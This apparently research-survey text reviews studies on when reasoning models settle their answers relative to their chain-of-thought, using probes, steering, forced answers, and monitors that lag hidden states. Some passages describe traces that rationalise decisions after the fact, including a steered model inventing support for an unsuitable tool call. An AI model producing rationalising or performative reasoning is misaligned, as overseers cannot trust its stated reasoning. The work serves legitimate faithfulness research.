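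In one example, a user asks the model to play "Baby Shark", but the only tool available sets the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B explains that it cannot play the song. With steering, it first notes in its trace that the tool doesn't fit the request, then suggests that the user might want the volume tool, and finally sets the volume to 100.

Two language models served as judges and compared the steered traces with the originals. Across both steered models and both sets of requests, the judges agreed on a label for 161 flips towards a tool call. In 156 of these, the trace either invented support for the call or acknowledged an obstacle and dismissed it. The judges also agreed on 88 flips away from a tool call, of which only 4 involved invented support. In most of the others, the model hedged at length, wavered between the two actions or argued fluently for not calling the tool. This difference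 may arise because a model has to make something up to justify calling a tool that doesn't fit, while a doubt is enough to justify not calling one that does.

Esakkiraja and colleagues conclude that reasoning models can encode an action before they start reasoning, and that the trace is often a rationalisation after the fact. But their steering has the same problem as Cox's. They applied it to the prompt and to every token the model wrote, so it acted directly on the trace throughout.

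One of the paper's comparisons suggests that the trace does more than justify a decision already made. On When2Call, steering Qwen3-4B most strongly towards a tool call flipped 62% of decisions with reasoning on and 29% with it off. Steering it most strongly away from a tool call flipped 49% with reasoning on and 18% with it off. If the early state had fixed the action and the trace only rationalised it, reasoning should have made little difference. The gap suggests that part of the effect ran through the trace, although a longer output also gives the steering more tokens to act on.

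By contrast, steering had little effect on GPT-OSS 20B, the only reasoning model Cox and colleagues tested. Its probe AUC was considerably lower than the ordinary models' on every task except anachronisms, where it exceeded 0.9. Even there, steering flipped hardly any more answers than the control did. Cox and colleagues suggest that reasoning models compute their answers mostly within the trace and depend less on any answer encoded before it.

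That may be true, but a failure of the method would produce the same result. Esakkiraja and colleagues left GPT-OSS out of their steering experiments because it is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only some of the network's parts, and steering it would need a different technique. A null result from steering means little unless the researcher has shown that the method can change an answer. Han and colleagues checked this on Qwen3.5-4B by steering right where the model writes its answer. None of 400 answers changed, so they drew no conclusion from their steering experiment.

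### Arithmetic worked out along the way

Multi-step arithmetic gives nearly the opposite picture. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, gave nine open models problems such as:

A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?

To find A, the model first has to find B, which is 5, and then add 1. The steps always appear in the same order in the traces, with "B = 5" first, then "A = 1 + 5", and finally "A = 6". All values are single digits, and the models solved almost every problem.

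For each variable, the team trained a separate linear probe at every token and layer to predict its value. They counted a value as available once some probe reached 90% accuracy. In Qwen2.5-7B, the best probe on the question's tokens was correct 17.9% of the time for A, the final answer, and 50.5% of the time for B. Accuracy for both rose to about 100% during the trace, typically a few tokens before the value appeared in the text. In the other eight models, accuracy for A before the trace never exceeded 26%.

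Before the trace began, the probes could reliably read only a value that the question stated outright, as in "B = 2". When the question included an equation that the answer did not need, the probes could not reliably read that equation's value at any point.

Kudo and colleagues then patched hidden states from one problem into another, while forcing the model to keep the original trace up to the token being tested. Patching states in the trace could change the final answer to the other problem's answer, but patching states in the question had little effect. They conclude that the trace faithfully reflects how the model computes its answer.

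The patching results support the narrower claim that the answer depends on the trace once the trace exists. By then the trace already contains "A = 1 + 5, A =", so the model doesn't need the question. Kudo and colleagues explicitly leave aside whether the state before the reasoning shapes the trace, which is the main issue in deciding whether the answer was fixed in advance. The probes do bear on that issue, and they recovered very little of A before the trace began.

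In the first version of the paper, which appeared in December 2024 as *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?*, Kudo and colleagues reported that models solve simple sub-problems before the trace and leave only the harder, multi-step ones for later. They now hold that models compute even the simple sub-answers during the trace.

The probes' 50.5% accuracy for B is well above chance, and memorised sums do not explain it. Single-digit numbers and results allow only 110 different sums and differences, so a probe with 10,000 training examples could easily learn that "2 + 3" goes with 5, even if the model had not added the numbers. To prevent this, the team kept every expression in the training problems out of the test problems. The model may therefore have partly computed B while reading the question. However, a linear probe can roughly add two numbers, so the accuracy could also come from the probe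 doing the addition.

### When to expect an early answer

Kudo and colleagues point out that their results and Cox's are compatible. A model can judge an anachronism or a social faux pas from knowledge it already has, and Cox's probes also performed poorly on logical deduction, the task most like arithmetic. A model is most likely to encode its answer early when it could have given the same answer without a reasoning trace. Anyone can check whether it could by asking the question many times with and without a trace, which doesn't require access to hidden states.

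In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) studied how four reasoning models chose whether to comply with or refuse harmful and harmless requests. A linear probe on the hidden state at the first token of the trace predicted the eventual choice with an AUC between 0.84 and 0.95, while the first word itself predicted almost nothing. Ri and colleagues also ran each request 32 times with reasoning and 32 times without. The majority choice was the same either way for 70 to 97% of requests, depending on the model and type of request. Reasoning changed the majority choice for up to 30% of requests, so the early signal is strong but has exceptions.

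At the other extreme, a model cannot solve some problems, such as Han and colleagues' synthetic puzzle, without writing out its steps. Llama-3.1-8B solved 17.8% of the puzzles without a trace, which is chance level, and 51.1% with one. Qwen3.5-4B solved 98.7% with a trace, yet a probe at the end of its prompt predicted the answer no better than chance. Larger probes only memorised more. The largest reached 95.9% accuracy on its training examples, but no probe exceeded 19.3% on new ones.

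*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) describes the same pattern in tasks such as finding the parity of a string of digits, where the answer became readable only after the model had counted them all. On other tasks it found early signals, but they predicted the answer less well than the model's own direct answers did. This fits the limit on what one forward pass can compute. If a problem exceeds that limit, a probe could find at most a guess before the reasoning begins.

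When a prompt suggests an answer, the model can settle on it without working anything out. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) uses probes before the reasoning trace begins to predict whether the reasoning will shift towards such a hint.

The form of the answer probably matters as well. Han and colleagues found no sign of the coming answer at the end of prompts for multiple-choice general-knowledge questions, many of which a model can answer directly. Their probe identified the right option 26.6% of the time, against 25% for guessing, although it easily detected a signal they had planted. It was meant to predict the answer's position in the list, whereas Cox's probes predicted its content. A model might represent that something is impossible well before it represents which letter stands for "impossible".

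The overturned answers about anachronisms show that "pre-committed" is often too strong a term, even when an early answer is clearly present. The social judgements come closest to meeting the full definition. Removing the trace changed at most 2% of them, and a misleading trace changed no more than 18% in four of the five models.

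## How the answer takes shape during the reasoning

If no answer can be read from a model's internal representations at the end of the prompt, the model must still arrive at one before it finishes. To find out when, researchers determine what the model would answer at many points along its reasoning trace.

### Three ways to read an answer midway

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma et al., 2026) compared three methods on two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B. The questions came from two multiple-choice benchmarks with four options per question. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mainly tests recall, while GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions that tend to need several steps.

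- An attention probe reads the hidden states of every token so far and gives each option a probability.
- For a forced answer, the experimenters cut the trace, insert the marker that ends the reasoning and the opening of an answer, and record how likely the model is to write each letter next.
- A monitor, here Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads the question and the trace so far and predicts which option the model will choose. It can also reply "N/A".

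All three methods predict the model's final answer, whether or not that answer is correct. The monitor can use only the text, so it shows roughly what a reader could tell, while the probe can use anything in the hidden states.

A forced answer shows what the model can do with its reasoning so far, but the model does more computation to produce it. If an experimenter cuts the trace for the pens problem after "4 × 6 = 24", the model can subtract 5 while it answers. A forced answer of 19 therefore doesn't show that the model had already worked out 19 before the cut.

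Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when the probe or the forced answer predicts the outcome well before the monitor can. *Reasoning Theater*, a summary by Goodfire, where most of the team works, adds that the word describes a mismatch between the text and the model's apparent internal state and does not imply deception.

### Why one token was not enough

An ordinary linear probe reads the hidden state of a single token. On DeepSeek-R1's MMLU-Redux traces, it predicted the final answer 31.85% of the time, averaged over all positions, compared with about 28% by chance. The attention probe reached 87.98%.

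An attention probe gives every token so far a learned weight, averages the hidden states using those weights, and classifies the average. Boppana and colleagues trained theirs on the beginnings of traces, cut at random lengths, so that it would work at any point in a trace. They attribute the difference to the model holding its answer only at certain tokens, whose positions vary from trace to trace. A probe that takes in all the text so far can find the answer wherever it is. Cox and colleagues' single-token probes worked because they always read the same token, the last one in the prompt.

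A probe's accuracy seems to depend on how much of the trace it can access. Han and colleagues gave an attention probe only the latest 64 tokens of traces by a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. A quarter of the way through the trace, the probe was right 29.4% of the time, against 26.7% for always picking the most common letter. Boppana and colleagues' probe, which had access to the whole trace so far, averaged 64.46% on the same model. The comparison is loose because that average includes the end of the trace, where both probes do well. Han and colleagues also treat their run as background because one of its controls failed.

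Looking back over the whole text also makes the probe harder to interpret. If the model has written "so B seems right", the probe can simply copy B from those tokens. Han and colleagues tested a probe on Qwen3-8B both before and after the trace first mentioned the final option, which was possible for 242 questions. The probe was right 73.1% of the time before the mention and 90.0% after, so most of the signal did not depend on the mention.

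An attention probe trained on random labels scored 28.24%. This result rules out memorisation, but the probe could still be computing the answers itself, a possibility that Boppana and colleagues suggest the result also rules out.

### The performativity rate

On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answer were highly accurate from the start of the trace, while the monitor lagged and then caught up. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started low and improved together. To put a number on this, the team measured how quickly each method's accuracy rose along the trace:

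performativity rate = | slope of probe accuracy − slope of monitor accuracy |

They smoothed the accuracy curves, took the slopes at intervals of 5% of the trace, and averaged them. They also calculated the rate using forced answers instead of the probe.

| Model and benchmark | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
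| GPT-OSS, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

Suppose the probe's accuracy rises from 80% to 98% over a trace and the monitor's rises from 40% to 98%. The slopes are 0.18 and 0.58, so the rate is their difference, 0.40, which is also the gap at the start. Whenever both methods end up equally accurate, the rate mostly reflects how far apart they began. If the probe stayed 20 points ahead throughout, the rate would be zero, even though the text would always lag behind the model. DeepSeek-R1's rate of 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond therefore means that the probe and the monitor improved at nearly the same pace. The probe was still somewhat ahead.

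The benchmarks differ sharply for DeepSeek-R1 but much less for GPT-OSS, whose rate on the hard questions is about half its rate on the easy ones.

The same question is harder for a smaller model, so model size is another way to vary difficulty. The team trained probes on four smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and tested them on MMLU-Redux. Average probe accuracy was 55.38% at 1.5 billion parameters, 64.46% at 7 billion, 71.81% at 14 billion and 73.41% at 32 billion. In the smallest model, accuracy began near chance and rose steeply only in the second half of the trace. The gap between probe and monitor was also smaller in the smaller models, which is consistent with their needing more of their reasoning. But many of the probes for the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models failed to train properly, so the differences between sizes are approximate.

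### What widens the gap at the start

The monitor's instructions account for some of its slow start. They tell it not to solve the question, to treat discussion of an option as neutral, and to prefer "N/A" to guessing too early. An "N/A" scores no better than a guess, even if the text already favors one option. The probe always outputs an option, and it was trained on thousands of labelled tokens to detect what tends to precede each answer. The performativity rate depends heavily on the starting gap, so a monitor that guessed more readily could lower the rate considerably.

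A weak monitor also doesn't prove that the text lacks the information. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues collected nine tasks in which a prompted GPT-5.2 monitor does badly at predicting something from a reasoning trace. Simple word-frequency classifiers often did better than prompted monitors. Training such a classifier on the same partial traces as the probe would give a fairer estimate of what the text reveals.

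The other complication is that the question itself may reveal the answer. Boppana and colleagues' probes beat chance while DeepSeek-R1 was still processing the question. *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies a model's decision whether to intervene, compared its probes with a classifier trained only on the prompt's text. The probes were only modestly better than the classifier before the reasoning, but far better after it.

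Surface cues are unlikely to explain the probe's results on MMLU-Redux, because word counts could hardly predict the answers to exam questions in 57 subjects. The probe must be drawing on knowledge stored in the model. Answers forced at the start were also accurate, so the model could often have answered without a reasoning trace. Much of the trace is therefore unnecessary for the answer, although even a strongly favored initial answer could still change during the reasoning.

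Two of the team's examples illustrate the difference. When asked what "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence in B stayed above 90% throughout. The probe also reached 90% for B on a question about Python 3, so an observer who stopped at 90% would have considered both answers decided. B would have been right in Python 2, but at step 38 the difference between versions came up in the reasoning, and the probe moved to C.

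### Changes of mind in the text

If a model keeps writing after it has settled on an answer, phrases such as "wait" and "let me reconsider" might be for show. To check, Boppana and colleagues had the monitor label every step where DeepSeek-R1 backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation. They called a trace confident if the probe stayed at 90% or above throughout, which was true of 215 of 522 MMLU-Redux traces.

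Confident traces contained 0.020 of these reversals per step and the others 0.045. For GPT-OSS the rates were 0.053 and 0.096. The team concludes that reversals reflect real uncertainty, and says in the abstract that they occur "almost exclusively" where the probe shows large shifts. That is too strong, because at 0.020 per step a confident trace of 100 steps would still contain two reversals on average, with no sign of uncertainty in the probe's output. Easy questions might also produce both high probe confidence and fewer reversals, without one affecting the other.

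If reversals reflect internal changes in the model's answer, they should occur close to shifts in the probe's estimates. The team looked for jumps of at least 20 percentage points in the leading option's probability, and for reversals within ten steps of them. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux, reconsiderations were about twice as common after a jump as in stretches without one, but this did not hold on GPQA-Diamond. In GPT-OSS, reversals seemed to come before the jumps, which could mean that writing down the doubt helped change the answer. Different window lengths and thresholds gave different patterns, so the order of events remains unclear.

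### Stopping when the probe is confident

If the rest of a trace rarely changes the answer, a model could stop early. Boppana and colleagues stopped each trace as soon as the probe's confidence in one option passed a threshold, and took the probe's choice as the answer. This only works if the probe is well calibrated, meaning, for example, that it is right about 95% of the time when it is 95% confident. The probes for DeepSeek-R1 were close to well calibrated on both benchmarks, but those for GPT-OSS were overconfident on GPQA-Diamond.

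Goodfire gives the following results, with a threshold of 95% for DeepSeek-R1:

| Benchmark and model | Share of original accuracy kept | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux, DeepSeek-R1 | 96.7% | 67.7% |
| MMLU-Redux, GPT-OSS | 94.9% | 61.3% |
| GPQA-Diamond, DeepSeek-R1 | 100.8% | 33.4% |
| GPQA-Diamond, GPT-OSS | 98.2% | 26.1% |

The apparent gain on GPQA-Diamond amounts to about one question. With the threshold lowered to 80%, DeepSeek-R1 used 50% fewer tokens on that benchmark and kept 97% of its accuracy.

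The losses on MMLU-Redux show that the remaining text sometimes helped. Goodfire also points out that if only accuracy matters, it can make sense for a model to keep reasoning when it is already confident.

### How often the forced answer changes

Averages over many questions can hide how the answer changes within a single trace. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had models answer after every sentence of their reasoning and recorded the sequence of answers. For Qwen3-4B, averaged over four tasks, the answer changed in only 32% of cases, and about 760 tokens of reasoning followed the last change.

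About three times in a typical maths trace, Qwen3-4B's forced answer changed and then changed back within a few sentences. The team treats these flips as noise and smooths them out by accepting a new answer only if it persists. The table shows the smoothed results, for Qwen3-4B on the main tasks and then for three harder benchmarks.

| Task | Traces in which the answer changed | Tokens after the last change (share of trace) |
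|---|---|---|
| Choosing a tool | 1.2% | 856 (57%) |
| Multiple choice | 33.0% | 867 (43%) |
| Writing a search query | 37.0% | 107 (45%) |
| Maths | 76.5% | 1,193 (52%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 51.1% | 1,765 (67%) |
| GPQA-Diamond | 56.2% | 2,259 (60%) |
| AIME 2026 | 72.8% | 1,654 (33%) |

The paper's title describes the tool-choice results well but fits maths poorly, because the model's answer without reasoning differed from its final answer in about three-quarters of the maths traces. The 760-token average should also be read with caution. The token counts seem to cover only traces in which the answer changed, since a trace with no change would otherwise count as 100%. If so, only about 12 of the 1,000 tool-choice traces are included, and together they count as much in the average as hundreds of maths traces.

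A settled answer can still be wrong. Accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam was 5.2%, so nearly all the answers that settled there were wrong. Similarly, *Concise-9B* (2026) reports that 65 to 67% of the reasoning came after the forced answer had reached its final value in traces that ended with a correct answer, and 59% in traces that ended with a wrong one.

Forcing an answer can also distort what it measures. Boppana and colleagues found that forced answers from their distilled models with 14 and 32 billion parameters became less accurate in the second half of the trace, while the probe did not. They suggest that a model interrupted mid-calculation may give whatever answer looks plausible at that point. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) cuts the trace only at natural boundaries, such as the end of an arithmetic step, and discards cases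 where the model resumes calculating instead of answering. This makes the remaining answers cleaner, but it removes the cases in which the model had the most left to work out.

The same study distinguishes whether the model can give the correct answer now from whether its answer stays correct at every later point. Datta and colleagues measure when the answer last changes, which concerns stability and can be identified only once the trace is complete. To stop early in practice, they trained a linear probe to predict from the last token of each sentence whether the current forced answer would match the final one. On multiple-choice questions, using the probe saved 483 tokens per question and lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, while stopping at random saved 513 tokens and lowered accuracy by 4.5 points.

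That probe reads a single token, and probes of that kind failed for Boppana and colleagues. But theirs had to predict which option the model would choose, whereas this one only has to detect whether the choice has settled. A model may well encode at each sentence whether its search has ended, without encoding the result again there.

### What the content of the trace contributes

When the answer improves during reasoning, the improvement could come from the trace's content or from the extra computation that more tokens allow. In *Reasoning as State Transition*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two explanations. They trained probes to predict the correct answer, which may differ from the one the model eventually gives. They call the probe's accuracy "representation quality". Most of their tests used seven models from the Qwen2.5-7B family, at different stages of training.

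Representation quality rose during the trace on difficult logic puzzles and competition maths. It stayed roughly flat on HaluEval, a test of factual accuracy that needs little reasoning. It fell on MuseD, a deduction task where the probes were nearly perfect from the start, and the drop was largest in strong reasoning models.

On hard problems, the model's state before the trace was a weak predictor of whether its answer would be correct. For a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 answering true-or-false maths questions, the probe predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.57 before the trace, barely above chance, and 0.90 after it. On logic puzzles, the AUC rose much less, from 0.51 to 0.62.

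To find the cause, Zhang and colleagues replaced the reasoning of the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B with dots or reasoning about an unrelated problem, each as long as the original trace, or with up to five repetitions of the question. None of these improved representation quality. When they supplied a trace written by another model, the probe's accuracy moved towards the accuracy it had on that other model with the same trace. Traces from DeepSeek-R1 also improved the representations of the base model, which had no training in reasoning.

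This is good evidence that the content matters more than the number of tokens, and it agrees with He and colleagues' proof that filler cannot raise a task's ceiling. It does not show that the model reasons its way to a better internal state, because a trace that states the right answer would make that answer easy to read from the internal state afterwards. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (2026) tested for such copying by removing every sentence that declared an answer before a model read the reasoning. This lowered accuracy on LogiQA, a set of logic questions, by only about half a percentage point. When the experimenters swapped in a wrong answer throughout the text, the model followed it only 6 to 8% of the time. These results make simple copying unlikely, but they come from different tasks. It would be easy to run the same check on Zhang and colleagues' puzzles.

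### How far difficulty explains the results

The three studies' results are consistent if the main factor is whether the model could have answered without reasoning. When it could have, as with many MMLU-Redux questions and nearly all tool choices, the early readings are already accurate, the forced answer seldom changes, and the reasoning adds little. Otherwise, the answer forms during the reasoning and depends on the content of the trace.

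Problem difficulty is a much worse explanation for how long a model keeps writing after its answer has settled. Qwen3-4B usually changed its answer while working on maths problems, but about half of the reasoning in those traces came after the last change. *Settle* (2026) found that the same model reached a lasting correct answer on 87.8% of MATH-500 problems, typically about a fifth of the way through the trace.

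*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) studied cases where reasoning was needed, keeping only traces in which the model had been wrong without reasoning and became much more confident with it. In GPT-OSS 20B, one sentence usually raised confidence far more than any other, with a jump typically 4.6 times the next largest. Where the jump came depended mostly on the model. Across four benchmarks, Gemma 4 26B reached it after 13 to 23% of its reasoning tokens and GPT-OSS 20B after 43 to 68%. Difficulty may therefore determine whether a model needs to reason, and training may determine how long it keeps checking after the jump.

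Scalena and colleagues call the text after the jump "epiphenomenal", meaning it has no effect on the answer. They tested this on AIME 2025 problems by changing numbers in GPT-OSS's traces. When they changed 20% of the numbers after the jump, 95% of answers stayed the same, compared with 61% when they changed the numbers before it. But when they changed the earlier text, they also removed everything after it, so nothing was left to correct the errors, whereas a model given corrupted later text could still read the intact reasoning that had produced its answer. And when they changed half of the numbers after the jump, 28% of answers changed, so the model clearly still reads that text.

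In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on seven benchmarks, checking at each step whether the hidden states already favoured the correct answer and whether that answer had appeared in the text. The hidden states and the text matched on 61.9% of steps. This rate varied widely between benchmarks but did not differ significantly between the four main models compared. Some of the benchmark effect may come from the format, since a short answer such as an option letter can appear in the text long before the hidden states favour it. On both easy and hard benchmarks, the most common mismatch was that the model kept writing after its answer had settled.

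Short traces leave less room for late steps that no longer influence the answer. In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), where traces had between 6 and 16 steps, the steps kept influencing the answer until 70 to 100% of the way through. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* likewise found that confident readings of the answer tended to appear near the end on maths and logic tasks.

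Nobody has yet directly tested whether question difficulty explains these results. MMLU-Redux and GPQA-Diamond also differ in subject and length, and Boppana and colleagues trained their probes only on MMLU-Redux, which could have made GPQA-Diamond answers look harder to read early on. Forced answers, which needed no training, showed the same pattern, so the probes' training probably doesn't fully explain it. Zhang and colleagues also probed for the correct answer, while the other two studies tracked the model's own answer, and these differ whenever the model is wrong. A better test would use one model and one benchmark, sort the questions by how often the model answers them correctly without a trace, and apply all three methods to the same traces.

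## Internal signals of correctness and confidence

Researchers also train probes to predict whether a model's answer will be right. A successful probe may have detected something other than correctness, though researchers often take it as a sign that the model internally represents whether its answer is right.

### The answer, its correctness and the model's confidence

In the pens problem, a probe might predict that the model will answer 19, that its answer will be correct, or that the model is sure of it. A model that adds the 5 instead of subtracting it might answer 29 on 98 of 100 attempts, making it sure but wrong. Correctness also depends on facts outside the model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) points out that a model need not represent correctness at all. In that study, hidden states improved predictions of correctness by at most about 3 percentage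 points over features of the prompt.

A probe can predict success without access to the answer. Suppose a model attempts the pens problem 100 times and an eight-digit multiplication 100 times, getting the first right 90 times and the second 10 times. A probe that detects only whether the prompt contains long numbers will score every attempt at the pens problem above every attempt at the multiplication. Its AUC for predicting success is 0.90, but it doesn't distinguish correct attempts from incorrect ones at either problem.

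### Predicting success before the first token

Afzal, Matthes and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing Before Saying*, tested whether a model's internal state at the last token of the prompt predicts whether its reasoning will succeed. They had Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B reason through maths problems from three datasets. For each model and dataset, they trained a small neural network on 10,000 problems and tested it on 1,000. The language model had solved half of the test problems, so guessing would score 50%. For comparison, they trained BERT, an older language model often used to classify text, on the prompt's wording alone.

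| Model | Dataset | Probe accuracy | BERT accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Algebra (AQuA) | 60.0% | 53.5% |
| Llama | Olympiad | 76.4% | 69.1% |
| Llama | School exams | 69.1% | 66.2% |
| Mistral | Algebra (AQuA) | 64.7% | 60.1% |
| Mistral | Olympiad | 71.8% | 68.8% |
| Mistral | School exams | 67.1% | 65.5% |

BERT came within 1.6 to 7.3 points of the probe's accuracy without seeing any hidden states. The smaller gaps could be noise, since each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points and the probe's results appear to come from whichever of the model's layers scored best on the test set.

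The probe was probably not reading an answer the model already had. Without a trace, Llama solved only 13 to 35% of the problems it solved with one. When the experimenters made it answer halfway through its trace, that answer matched its eventual one in only 28 to 42 of 100 cases, depending on the dataset. Yet on the Olympiad problems, the probe was about as accurate before the trace (76.4%) as after it (75.9%).

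Both models always wrote the most likely next token, so each question had only one trace. The results therefore can't separate a question the model tends to get right from an attempt that is going well. The experimenters also cut traces off at 512 tokens. Llama's Olympiad traces averaged about 400 tokens, so many must have come close to the limit, and the probe may have predicted some failures by detecting that a problem needed a long solution.

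### Checking answers along the way

In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a probe to predict whether the answers a reasoning model tries out before its final one are correct. They tested QwQ-32B and five models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They split each reasoning trace wherever words such as "wait" or "alternatively" suggested a new line of reasoning. Gemini 2.0 Flash extracted the answer from each part and judged whether it was correct. The probe read the last layer's hidden state at the end of each part.

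For the distilled Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the correctness probe's AUC was 0.82 on school maths, 0.84 on the MATH benchmark and 0.67 on logic puzzles. A linear probe was often enough. A probe trained on school maths scored only 0.56 on the logic puzzles, close to chance. One trained on the puzzles scored between 0.74 and 0.81 on maths, but its probabilities there were badly calibrated. A general correctness signal should have transferred better.

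On MATH, the same model's states also predicted whether the next intermediate answer would be right. The predictions were about 65% accurate a tenth of the way towards that answer, 69% halfway and 79% at the end. Most of the early gain came in the first tenth, so the signal could just as well reflect the question or the chosen approach as progress on the calculation.

Zhang and colleagues then stopped the model as soon as the probe's estimated probability that an intermediate answer was correct reached 85%. This saved about 24% of tokens and lowered accuracy only from 88.6% to 88.2%. At similar token use, stopping after a fixed number of intermediate answers gave 82.5% accuracy, compared with 87.4% for the probe. The team concludes that the model encodes correctness but fails to use it. The experiment shows only that an outside program can use the signal, since the team never altered the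 signal to see whether the model's reasoning changed.

### Forecasts made before the reasoning

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) compared a model's immediate answers with those it gave after reasoning. The 32-billion-parameter model had been trained to predict news events, such as which court will hold a rapper's first hearing. They made it answer immediately by giving it an empty reasoning block. On 67% of test questions, this forced answer matched the one it gave most often after reasoning. Its stated confidence without reasoning also closely tracked its stated confidence after reasoning, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

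The forced pass gives a probability for each candidate answer. The team measured how widely these probabilities were spread with the entropy

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*

where *pᵢ* is the probability of candidate *i*. *H* is zero when one candidate has all the probability, and about 0.69 when two candidates share it equally. They sorted the 302 test questions into thirds by *H*:

| Spread of candidate answers | Accuracy, forced answer | Accuracy, after reasoning |
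|---|---|---|
| Low | 54% | 56% |
| Middle | 35% | 39% |
| High | 9% | 13% |

Sarfati and colleagues say that reasoning helps on the middle third of questions and barely helps on the last third, but the gain is 4 points in both. Each third has about 100 questions, so differences this small are unreliable. The spread does clearly predict whether the answer will be right.

They then trained a classifier on the spread and similar measures to decide which questions the model should answer without reasoning. This saved 30 to 47% of tokens and kept accuracy within about a point of full reasoning. However, reasoning improved accuracy by only 1.9 points on the main test set, so skipping it risked little accuracy. The classifier also beat one based on the model's stated confidence, which is a more informative result. They suggest this is because stated confidence reflects how hard a question is, which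 is a poor guide to whether reasoning would change the answer.

The routing used forced answers, but the team also trained probes for correctness on an 8-billion-parameter version of the model. At the end of the prompt, the probes reached an AUC of about 0.76. A probe late in the trace scored 0.756 and the model's stated confidence scored 0.758, so the probe was no better at identifying correct forecasts. However, the probe's probabilities were closer to the actual success rates, with an average gap of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for stated confidence.

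Another test suggests that such probes may partly measure confidence. Removing news articles from the prompt or inserting false ones shifted a similar probe's output in the same direction as the model's stated probability in 84% of cases. A false article can make a model more confident without making its answer correct, so a signal of correctness should not always follow the model's confidence.

### Separating correctness from difficulty

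Any of these probes could score well by detecting how hard a question is for the model. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, shows why the usual test can't rule this out. Some of the pairs of right and wrong attempts that AUC compares come from the same question and the others from different questions, so

AUC = λ × AUC within questions + (1 − λ) × AUC between questions

where λ is the share of pairs from the same question. In the example with pens and multiplication, there are 100 right and 100 wrong attempts, which make 10,000 pairs. Of these, 1,800 come from the same problem, so λ is 0.18. The probe that looks for long numbers scores 0.5 on those pairs, because it gives both attempts the same score, and about 0.99 on the rest. The weighted average is 0.90. With only one attempt per question, as in the study by Afzal and colleagues, λ is zero and the AUC contains no information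 about individual attempts.

Predicting correctness from problem difficulty alone can produce scores as high as those of published probes. For about 192,000 DeepSeek-R1 solutions, Bulut predicted whether each was correct from the model's success rate on its other attempts at the same problem. This predictor reached an AUC of 0.873 without using the solution itself.

Bulut also reconstructed a published type of probe that predicts success from the first four tokens of a trace. The data consisted of 256 attempts by a distilled 7-billion-parameter model at each of 128 maths problems. Across problems, the probe's AUC was 0.849. On the 22 problems with enough right and wrong attempts to compare, its average AUC within each problem was 0.496, which is chance. The within-problem AUC stayed at chance at every point tested up to 512 tokens. A probe trained to find differences within problems peaked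 at 0.556.

*Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) found a similar drop in four other models, using probes 15% of the way through the trace. On logic puzzles, the average AUC was 0.72 across questions and 0.52 within them. Measures of a model's certainty about its own tokens are also less accurate within a question. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026), one such measure ranked correct attempts above wrong ones with an AUC of 0.801 when the attempts came from different questions and 0.583 when they came from the same one.

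The control is therefore to sample many traces for each question and compare right and wrong traces only within that question. For intermediate answers, researchers could make the comparison within a single trace. Zhang and colleagues had such answers but pooled them across questions. Bulut predicts that the control would shrink their results substantially, but nobody has yet run it on their data.

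Every attempt at a question is in the same state before the trace begins, so a probe at that point can't distinguish attempts that will succeed from those that will fail. At best, it can estimate how often the model will succeed on that question. This estimate is useful for deciding when to let a model reason, but it can't show that the model represents whether a particular line of reasoning is correct.

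Some signal of correctness remains when probes compare only traces for the same question. He et al. trained probes on such pairs and reached AUCs between 0.61 and 0.94 near the end of the trace. The text may contain the same signal, though. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe on the first 48 tokens picked the correct answer from a pair 76% of the time when the wrong answer came earlier in its trace, but only 52% of the time otherwise. A simple word-based classifier did as well as the probe. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) found that a rule based on length alone beat its probes in all 20 runs. A convincing test would have to control for length, timing and wording as well as difficulty.

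### Steering towards correct reasoning

A signal that tracks correctness might still be a proxy that the model does not use to reach its answer. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a signal plays a causal role, using a synthetic task called ChainSearch. The task is based on the numbers game Countdown, in which a player combines six numbers to reach a target. In a smaller version with the numbers 2, 3 and 10 and a target of 32, adding 2 and 3 leaves 5 and 10, which cannot make 32. The model has to write BACK to restore the original numbers. It can then multiply 3 by 10 and add 2.

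A model with 3 million parameters, trained on such traces, solved about 71% of new problems. Each step had one label for whether the target was still reachable without going back and another for whether the final answer would be correct. Reachability can change from step to step, so a fixed property of the problem can't fully account for it. Linear probes could predict both labels, and their AUC for final-answer correctness reached about 0.94 by the end of the trace.

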